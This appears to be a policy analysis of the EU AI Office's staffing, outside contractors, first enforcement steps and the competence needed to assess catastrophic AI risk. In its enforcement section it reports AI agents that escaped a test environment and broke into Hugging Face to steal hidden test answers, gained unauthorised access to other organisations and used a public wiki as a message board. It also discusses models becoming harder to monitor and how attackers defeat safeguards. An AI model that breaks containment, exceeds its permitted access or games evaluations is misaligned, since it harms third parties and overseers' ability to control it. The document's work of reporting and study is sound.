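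The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. In *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, McNeil (2026) described the office as already expanding by that number, but Soares reports that the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. In its recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the European Commission estimates about 40 openings during 2027 and reserves the right to postpone or cancel them. These are very probably the same posts, so adding the two numbers would count them twice. If the Commission fills them all and nobody leaves, the two enforcement units will have roughly 110 people by the end of 2027.

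The AI Office has missed staffing plans before. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, according to Transformer, but by July 2026 it had still not reached the resulting total of about 160. In November 2025, MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan to add 53 staff to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can test AI systems.

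### Pay, nationality and the pace of hiring

The AI Office competes for staff with the companies it supervises. Transformer found that the Office's job advertisements offered salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax on their salaries. The pay is good by university standards, but technical employees at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, told Transformer that the salaries "don't compete" with what AI experts can earn elsewhere. The Commission's rigid pay scales make it hard for managers to make an exception for a particularly good candidate.

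Hiring also takes several months, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. Employees must be EU citizens. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thinks there is political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, though he doubts there is a formal quota for each. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface says that Europe has few AI specialists and that many of them prefer the United States, London or Paris to Brussels.

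Despite this, the office has recruited some well-qualified people. Jan Brauner came to the safety unit from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. The Commission also hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. Some people with public-service motives will evidently accept lower pay. Retaining staff is a separate problem, and at least two employees left for the AI Security Institute in 2025.

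In its 2026 recruitment notice, the Commission seeks specialists in loss of control, weapons risks, cyberattacks and manipulation, as well as people who can test models, study their internal workings or protect their parameters from theft. The 40 posts also include lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so fewer than 40 will go to technical experts.

The employment terms are less attractive than the job descriptions. Successful candidates get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. They must pass the EU's general staff selection tests and know a second EU language. A researcher with an offer from a frontier developer would need a strong reason to accept these terms. The temporary contracts are also hard to reconcile with recital 29 of the Omnibus, in which the legislators called for "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" with deep technical expertise.

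### Expertise bought from outside

The AI Office buys some expertise it cannot easily hire. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described a €9,080,000 tender for technical help assessing the risks of general-purpose models. Five of the six contracts each cover one type of risk: weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and "sociotechnical" risks to society.

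Under the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could contribute to a particular harm, and turn the results into scenarios and thresholds. They then develop tests that only the Commission possesses. Secrecy is useful because a developer could train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and its score would then be a poor measure of its abilities.

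The thresholds could be just as useful. Because developers define their own levels of risk under the Code, an official with no independent standard can only check whether a company's reasoning is consistent. The office's own threshold would give that official something to compare the company's limit with. It would not bind the company, but a developer with a much looser limit would be expected to explain why.

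A group led by FAR.AI, a research organisation, won the contract on weapons risks. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the group will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models over three years. SecureBio (2026), which will write the biological tests, already had a similar contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The other partners include SaferAI and GovAI, two non-profits that study AI risk.

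Contracts like this let the office use American and British specialists whom it could not employ. But if all six contracts run for three years, the tender comes to about €3 million a year, a small sum for testing the products of companies that spend billions. When a contract ends, the experts leave and take much of their experience with them. The office also still needs its own staff to judge whether a contractor's test was any good.

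There are also few suitable contractors. Christoph thinks the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the AI Office's own staff. Gleave, who advises the office as a member of the scientific panel, co-founded FAR.AI, which works for the office as a contractor. This overlap is to be expected in a field with so few experts, and it does not seem to break the panel's conflict-of-interest rules, which are mainly about ties to AI providers.

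### The comparison with the UK AI Security Institute

Critics often compare the AI Office with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 to study the abilities and risks of advanced AI. Transformer's figures for the institute date from August 2025, making them almost a year older than the latest figures for the AI Office.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
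| Total staff | 145 (July 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Staff closest to model testing | 38 in the AI safety unit | About 90 technical staff |
| Early funding | €46.5 million | £100 million |
| Who can apply | EU citizens | Nearly all nationalities for many technical roles |
| Legal power to demand access to models | Yes, since August 2026 | No |

The second row is a better comparison than the totals because so many of the AI Office's employees do unrelated work. The safety unit has fewer than half as many people as the institute had technical staff a year earlier. Besides studying models, the unit has to write legal decisions and answer developers' lawyers, while the institute has no law to enforce. Transformer counts well over 100 responsibilities for the office as a whole.

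The British government set the institute up differently from the start. The institute can pay more than normal civil service salaries, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that it had the freedom of a start-up within government. Its early funding was nearly two and a half times the AI Office's, according to figures from the Center for Future Generations. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules and funds Transformer's publisher, said it was hard to understand why the EU had been "much less ambitious".

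The institute also has a longer public record of testing. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which the developers had voluntarily let them test before release. The AI Office had no right to demand access until August 2026, and The Next Web reported that the office and its contractors had struggled in the preceding months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

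Britain's experience shows that a government can build a capable testing team within two or three years if it is willing to pay and to hire foreigners. It does not show that such a team could do the AI Office's job, because developers can stop cooperating with the British institute whenever they like, and the institute cannot order them to fix what the tests reveal. The EU has the legal powers that the institute lacks, but too few testers.

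### What would be adequate

The Omnibus added Article 64(3), which says the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources" to enforce the Act, "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". Recital 29 adds that the office should be able to do its work within reasonable timeframes. Members of the European Parliament can quote these words in budget negotiations. However, the text specifies no amount, and the condition about the budgetary procedure means that the institutions that set the EU's budget still decide the office's funding.

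Five members of Parliament from several political groups wrote to the Commission on 18 May 2026 to warn that the office's planned resources did not appear to match "the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks", The Next Web reported. One of them, the German conservative Axel Voss, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people.

Pour Demain, a European think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph, who reports the recommendation, gives no calculation behind the number. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks asked for the same figure in an open letter. The figure is best read as an informed estimate of the scale needed. It is more than double the two enforcement units' present staff of about 72, and some 50 more than they would have if the Commission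 filled all its 2027 posts.

Any staffing target depends on how the office works. If it tested every new frontier model itself, even 160 people might struggle, since developers release new versions every few months and each of the Code's four risks needs different specialists. If it mainly read developers' reports and tested a few models it had doubts about, it could manage with fewer. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who wants the office to use its powers early and actively, told Soares that it should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. SaferAI is one of the office's contractors, but her advice is sensible for any regulator with 38 safety staff.

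The Commission says the office has more expertise than its critics suggest and will soon have more people. In her reply to Parliament, Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that they get help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and a specialist unit elsewhere in the Commission. She added that from August developers would have to provide information and, where necessary, access to their models. The official who spoke to Soares said the 38 proposed posts would allow the office to carry out its new tasks efficiently.

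This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the AI Office has no technical capacity, but it is less convincing on whether that capacity is sufficient or covers the right subjects. ENISA can help judge whether a model can break into computer networks, but it is much less useful for judging whether a model can help someone grow a virus. Voss was still dissatisfied in the autumn. In remarks that Uuk's newsletter summarised in October, he said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit a technology that changes so quickly.

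## The first enforcement steps and the AI agent incidents of 2026

Voss spoke after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computers. The best-documented break-in took place in July 2026, a few weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Article 55's duties had already applied to frontier developers for almost a year, so the case is a fair test of what each checker could have known and done.

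### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out an entire intrusion into part of its production infrastructure. The agent had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that the agent had tampered with public models or datasets, but was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data. Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that the agent took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

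Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI said its own models had driven the intrusion, including GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time, and a more capable model it had not yet released. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack computer systems and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The Next Web reported that the models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the hidden answers to the test.

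Touzet of SaferAI said "we got lucky this time" and called the episode a warning shot about two of the four risks named in the Code of Practice, cyber offence and loss of control.

More cases came to light over the following weeks. An Anthropic model had gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 5 September OpenAI confirmed its agents had used a wiki from the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Six days later, independent researchers published evidence that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

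### What the product checks could have caught

Self-assessment and notified bodies played no part in these events. The high-risk duties begin only in December 2027, but an earlier start would have made no difference, because OpenAI was measuring what its models could do and no high-risk system, such as a hiring tool or medical device, was involved.

A recruitment firm that had built its CV tool on GPT-5.6 Sol and worked through the Annex VI self-assessment in June would have found nothing about hacking. After 21 July it would have had good reason to ask OpenAI whether the model could take unwanted actions inside the tool, but it would have learned of the danger from the news rather than from its assessment.

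A notified body could have done slightly more by retesting a product it had certified, but it would have had no right to inspect OpenAI's test environment. Even if frontier models needed a certificate before sale, that requirement would not have covered the more capable model, because OpenAI had not yet put it on the market.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Before the intrusion, only OpenAI knew that it was about to run these models with reduced safeguards. As a signatory of the Code, it had to assess both risks involved in the episode. The Code also encourages this kind of test, because reducing a model's safeguards helps to bring out its full abilities. A thorough assessment can therefore be dangerous in itself, and the quality of the test environment matters as much as that of the test.

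It is disputed whether the Act applied to this test. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The lawyers Constantin cites think this puts such testing outside the Act. In October, Uuk summarised a *New York Times* investigation that more cautiously placed the breach in a murky area for enforcement. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and no such trial was planned here.

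Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. This is one good argument against applying the exemption to everything that happens before release, because the word "development" would then have little effect. A defender of the exemption could reply that the word still has an effect, since a developer must look back at development risks once it releases the model.

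The other argument concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, which was apparently already on the market. An exemption for testing before release does not obviously cover a released model, even if the developer tests it alongside an unreleased one. OpenAI's legal position would have been stronger if only the unreleased model had been involved, which is an uncomfortable result because that model was the more capable one.

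The Commission appears to take the wider view, though no court has ruled on the matter. According to Constantin, Virkkunen said on 9 October that the AI Office had asked developers about security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The AI Office would have little reason to ask this if the Commission thought containment during tests was outside its remit.

### Incident reports and the corporate blog

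Article 55 also requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment (reproduced in DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined. The theft of credentials or datasets does not clearly qualify.

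The Code is clearer, because it sets a five-day deadline for the first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI publicly identified its models on 21 July, so its report under the Code was due by 26 July at the latest. A company that had not signed the Code could more easily have argued that it owed no report.

Legal commentators have read the duty differently. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Herbosch and Hannes Bastians conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena use the same incident to argue for better rules on sharing information.

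OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office. But Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained in July that an agent had compromised another company's systems "and we learned of it from a corporate blog". That may be truer of Parliament than of the AI Office, since incident reports go to the office and not to members of Parliament. Outsiders cannot tell whether the office knew before the blog post appeared. Cornelißen writes that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier declined in September to say when OpenAI's report had arrived.

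The Commission's first public response was mild. An official told Soares in late July that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, described Europe's reaction to the intrusion as "silence".

OpenAI's record on the other incidents gives Benifei's complaint more force.

| OpenAI incident | How it became public | Report to the AI Office |
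|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its models on 21 July | Yes |
| Wiki in Graz | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Probably not, but accounts conflict |
| RubyGems, May | Independent researchers described it on 11 September | None by 18 September |

Sources disagree about which incident was covered by the OpenAI report that the Commission confirmed to Reuters on 7 September. Cornelißen takes it to be about the wiki, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion and neither of the other two incidents. Euractiv's account deserves more weight because it is later and its reporter had questioned a Commission spokesperson about OpenAI's reporting. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have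 Owed*, argued the day after the Reuters story that the Act may not have required OpenAI to file.

Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, as covering only its gravest incidents. The Act defines those loosely enough to allow that reading, and misuse of a wiki is not a catastrophe. But small incidents can be the most useful warnings. In May, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents were behaving unexpectedly on a software registry. If the AI Office had known at the time, it could have asked how the company contained its models, though it could not yet have compelled an answer.

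The Commission has tried to make reporting easier by publishing a template for developers and clarifying that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. In mid-September, OpenAI announced its own framework for faster reporting and disclosed further cases in which its models had taken unexpected actions.

### Access to Mythos and the role of ENISA

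The AI Office had faced a related difficulty before the July intrusion. In spring 2026, European politicians became concerned about Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at cyberattacks. Parliament invited Anthropic to a hearing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Polish member Piotr Müller asked the Commission whether it had the technical capacity to enforce the rules on such models.

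By the time Virkkunen replied in June, Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, as Pisonero Hernández reported. The AI Office was struggling to get access. Until August, the company could decide which European body would see the model.

In July the Commission presented an action plan on cybersecurity and AI that promised a blueprint for "structured access" to advanced models. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen called the Commission's response to such models "immediate" and said it had worked with member states, AI providers and industry. This is a fair description of the meetings, but it is less convincing on access, because the AI Office still lacked access to some models at the end of that month.

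According to Cornelißen, ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both. This was progress, but ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, so its findings can lead to an order or a fine only if the AI Office acts on them.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Some press accounts give 29 August. The earlier date comes from Mätzler, who dealt with the requests directly, so it is very probably the day they were sent, and the later date the day the news became public.

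Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers received a request. Regnier described two strands, one on the safety and security of the most advanced models and one mainly on copyright and transparency. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55.

The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler found misleading because they were not so simple. Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple request" but risks a fine for a misleading answer. The AI Act is stricter because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer for ignoring a request as well as for answering it falsely or incompletely.

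Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The requests showed recipients that this leniency had ended and that the office now expected companies to have checked whether their models fall under the rules, prepared their documentation and, where the Act requires one, appointed a representative in the EU. A developer that had put off this work during the first year would have had to do it at short notice.

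How the AI Office chose the recipients is less clear. In September the Commission indicated that the requests had gone mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the office, but did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. In October Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Both descriptions could be accurate if she meant only the strand on safety and security.

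On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. According to Constantin, both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said in Dublin the same day that the office's requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. She did not name the companies.

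### From questions to measures

When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Regnier gave the Commission's sharpest public answer so far. He said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had never before mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents.

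The Commission had the procedures to act on this. An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August, governs how it evaluates models and conducts proceedings that may lead to a fine. The regulation covers the technical means of access, the choice of independent experts and a company's right to respond to preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

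So far the Commission has mostly used its power to request information. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

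The question about effects in the EU matters legally because the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market, and OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies. A wiki in Austria is a clearer European connection, although the harm there was much smaller. The question about monitoring concerns future incidents, which a developer may not notice if it cannot follow what its model is doing.

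By early December the Commission had announced no formal evaluation of a named model, no proceeding that could lead to a fine and no order to restrict or recall a model. Journalists who write that it is "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic are describing requests for documents.

### Prompt enforcement or reliance on disclosure

The Commission can argue that it has moved at a reasonable pace. It sent requests to more than 30 companies within a month of getting its powers, rejected voluntary documents from two of the most powerful developers, and asked further questions in November. Regulators normally gather facts before they order anything, and a court would probably overturn a recall based on newspaper reports. The AI Office also could not have compelled OpenAI to do anything in July.

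Politics may be another reason for caution. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. The first fine or recall under the AI Act would very likely hit an American company too.

Critics point out that there is no sign the AI Office discovered any of these incidents itself. Hugging Face discovered the July intrusion, OpenAI identified the models, and independent researchers found the RubyGems case four months after it happened. The office later asked the companies to count their own incidents and describe their own improvements.

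An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in Uuk's November newsletter, makes this criticism in detail. Three AI policy and safety organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote it with the support of two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

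The critics have the stronger argument about how the AI Office gets its information, but it is too early to call its response slow. Article 92 lets the Office test a model instead of relying on the developer's answers, and the summer's events gave it an obvious reason to do so. Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement were likely to set the tone for years. The six months from August end in early February 2027, so the Commission still has time to open an evaluation.

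The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a channel for companies that build on others' models, and a whistleblower tool, none of which depends on a developer's willingness to report. The whistleblower tool could be the most valuable for incidents during internal testing, because a developer's own staff may be the only people who know that anything went wrong.

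## Competence: what an assessor must know to judge a catastrophic risk

The AI Office gets information from incident reports, test results and complaints by a developer's staff, but someone then has to work out how dangerous the model is. The candidates include product certifiers, auditors and AI researchers, whose work differs a good deal. Skill in one kind of assessment does not carry over to the others.

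### Three different tasks

An assessor's most familiar task is checking a product against a specification. A laboratory fills a pressure vessel with water, raises the pressure to a stated level and looks for leaks. For AI, an assessor might run face-recognition software on a fixed set of photographs and compare its error rate with a limit. The assessor must run the test properly, but someone else has already decided which test to use and what result is good enough.

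Auditing an organisation means checking whether it follows its own procedures. If a company's policy requires two engineers to review every change to the training data, the auditor might pick twenty changes and look for two names on each. The auditor needs to understand how such companies work, but does not have to decide whether two reviewers are enough.

Judging an unfamiliar risk is harder because nobody has settled on a test or a limit. To judge whether a new model could help a small group start an epidemic, the assessor has to work out how the group might proceed, which steps most people fail at today, and whether the model would help the group complete them. It helps to know why the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, failed to make effective biological weapons in the 1990s. The assessor also needs to know how far to trust a test in which the model appeared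 to be of no use.

European accreditation covers the first two tasks. Jacobs and colleagues describe a family of standards with separate requirements for product certifiers, management system auditors, testing laboratories and inspection bodies. Accreditation as an inspection body does not show that an organisation can assess a quality management system. If a management system auditor's work also involves a product, accreditors want proof that the auditor can "make professional judgments related to product requirements". None of these standards is about estimating the size of a new hazard.

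### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about using certifiers for frontier AI can argue from four premises:

1. Conformity assessment shows that a product or organisation meets specified requirements.
2. No agreed specification exists for catastrophic AI risks.
3. The assessor must therefore judge the risk itself.
4. Nobody selected or trained the existing certifiers to do that.

If all four are true, the public would learn very little from an existing notified body's certificate about whether a frontier model could cause a catastrophe. The argument concerns only competence, so it would apply even to an honest certifier with no financial interest in the result.

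The first premise follows the legal definition, but the argument depends mainly on the other premises. ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary standard for conformity assessment, allows requirements to be general as well as detailed, and allows inspectors to use professional judgement in applying general ones. A law could require that a model pose no unacceptable risk of mass casualties, and an assessor could then certify that it met this requirement. The assessor would still have to decide what was unacceptable and how large the risk was.

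### What the standards and the Code specify

The European standards for AI come from JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission's 2023 request covered ten subjects: risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

Critics sometimes complain that AI standards protect companies rather than the public, which is a fair description of some international standards. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the international guidance on AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, builds on it. Under that definition, a hiring tool that rejects disabled applicants is a risk to its maker because the maker might face a lawsuit or lose customers. The Commission instead asked JTC 21 for a standard on risks to health, safety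 and fundamental rights, in line with the Act's definition of risk.

JTC 21's work is therefore about harm to people, but mainly harm from a particular high-risk system in its intended use or foreseeable misuse. It does not cover what a terrorist could do with a frontier model. EN 18286, the only standard with legal effect so far, is also a standard for procedures. An auditor can use it to examine how a company manages quality, but it does not limit how much a model may help someone make a weapon.

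In its request, the Commission also asked for criteria to judge the competence of people who carry out conformity assessments. Such criteria would be useful even for ordinary products, but by October the Commission had not cited any standard that contained them.

Outsiders also find it hard to follow how the committees reach their decisions. On 27 November the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). According to EUbusiness, the standard-setting reforms that the Commission proposed in October aim instead for greater speed and better representation of smaller companies, neither of which would bring a biosecurity specialist onto a committee.

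The Code of Practice is much closer to a specification for catastrophic risk. It names four risks, describes how to assess them and sets out who is qualified to do the testing. An assessor could check most of this without knowing much biology.

But the Code leaves the most important decision, how much risk is acceptable, to each developer. An assessor can confirm that a developer has defined a tier for dangerous biological capability, but has no reference for checking whether the tier is set at the right level. The second premise therefore holds for acceptable risk, though not for procedures.

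Assessors may agree on how to test models before they agree on how much risk is acceptable. Christoph reports that an international network of governments, including the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, is developing shared evaluation methods. If it succeeds, two assessors testing the same model should get similar results, but they could still disagree about whether those results were good enough for release.

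### Counting failures

Even without an agreed specification, an assessor can test the model many times and count the failures. But catastrophic failures have to be extremely rare, and proving that they are takes a great many tests, so this method is hard to use in place of a difficult judgement.

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each test and the tests are independent. The chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level of confidence, the assessor sets this chance equal to 5%:

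(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

| Tests with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model that passes 300 tests in a row could still fail 10,000 times in a million uses. To show that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million, a company would need about 3 million tests without a failure. If an expert spent a minute checking each answer, this would take 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work. Software can do some of the checking, but then the assessor has to know how often the software is wrong.

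Whether a bound of 1% is good enough depends on the harm. A document-sorting tool that misfiles one page in a hundred is a nuisance, but a chatbot with millions of users could cause a disaster if it gives out a workable method for making a pathogen once in a million conversations.

The calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use, and deliberate misuse breaks that assumption. An attacker searches for weaknesses that ordinary users would find only by accident. Once the attacker finds wording that defeats the model's safeguards, it may work nearly every time, and the attacker can share it. Safeguards that fail once in a million random tests can therefore fail close to 100% of the time against attackers, who pose the greatest risk.

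Even an unskilled attacker can succeed by trying many times. If a safeguard fails 1% of the time, the same equation as before gives someone who makes 300 independent attempts about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. A developer can reduce the danger by watching for repeated attempts and closing accounts, but not when people run the model on their own computers.

Good testers behave like attackers, so 300 failed attempts by experts are much stronger evidence than 300 random questions. There is no formula for how much stronger, because that depends on how the testers compare with the people who will later attack the model, and an assessor has to judge that.

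### Auditing the process instead

Aviation regulators faced a similar problem long ago. Under European and American rules for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, which usually means no more than about one in a billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

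For software, the regulators therefore rely on a demanding development process. Developers have to trace the code to written requirements, test it thoroughly and have some of the work independently reviewed. The rules are strictest for software whose failure could bring down the aircraft. An assessor can therefore approve safety-critical software without estimating its failure rate, which is a serious objection to the third premise.

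For AI, Jacobs and colleagues want assessors to examine both the organisation and the system, because a single inspection reveals so little. They think neither check is enough on its own.

But the comparison with aviation has an important weakness. Engineers can trace a line of flight-control code to the requirement it serves, whereas a neural network has no such line that stops it from helping with a pathogen. Aviation also has decades of accident records as evidence that its procedures work, and nobody has comparable evidence about frontier developers' procedures. A company could follow all its own procedures and still release a dangerous model because it had set the wrong threshold.

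Audits can still find serious problems. Under the Code, a developer must give the people responsible for systemic risk enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must promote a healthy risk culture. In its analysis of the Code, the European Commission compares these duties with good practice in other safety-critical industries. An auditor who knows no virology could find out whether the biology team got the computing time it asked for. Judging a company's risk culture takes more experience, but a good auditor may notice that nobody there has ever delayed a release.

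Some dangerous mistakes are quite ordinary. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment. A competent IT security auditor might have found the escape route before the models did, even without being able to judge how dangerous the models were.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British nuclear operators must produce one for their plants. The operator writes the case because it knows the plant best, and the regulator's specialists in fields such as fault analysis and civil engineering look for weaknesses in it. The Code's Model Report works in much the same way.

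*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, sorts the possible arguments that advanced AI is safe into four types. Each type requires something different from a reviewer.

| Argument | What the developer claims | What a reviewer has to be able to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause the catastrophe | Whether the tests brought out its full abilities, and what the harm would require |
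| Control | Safeguards would prevent the catastrophe | How people, or the model itself, might defeat the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the catastrophe but will not | Whether its good behaviour in tests will continue in use |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser considers the model safe | Whether the adviser deserves to be believed |

Inability is usually the simplest argument to review, but developers can rely on it less and less. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices trying to develop biological weapons. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI can hardly argue that its best models are incapable of a serious cyberattack. Reviewers therefore increasingly have to assess arguments about control and trustworthiness, for which there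 are fewer established methods.

A safety case reduces the reviewer's work because the developer has to collect the evidence and lay out the reasoning, but the reviewer still needs expertise, as the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 showed. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. It had a safety case, prepared by the manufacturer BAE Systems with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people involved had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been flying for so long.

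An auditor could have noticed that parts of the Nimrod safety case were unfinished, but only someone who understood the aircraft could have recognised that fuel could reach a hot pipe. The problem is worse for frontier AI, because the missing hazard may be something no model has done before. At least one person outside the developer therefore has to know enough to see what the developer left out. The third premise is too strong if it means that every assessor must judge the risk from scratch.

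### How much weight tests can bear

A reviewer of a safety case also has to know how far to trust its test results. Even specialists are finding this difficult. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, is best known for measuring their "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. They also warn, in the second half of the title, that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

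Part of the difficulty is that comparing models with people takes a lot of skilled work. Most of the tasks behind METR's original measurements took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so they became too easy for better models. Having three people attempt each of 100 tasks lasting 27 hours would take 8,100 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. A large team could do this faster, but it might have to start again with harder tasks a few months later.

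The results also need careful interpretation. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in length.

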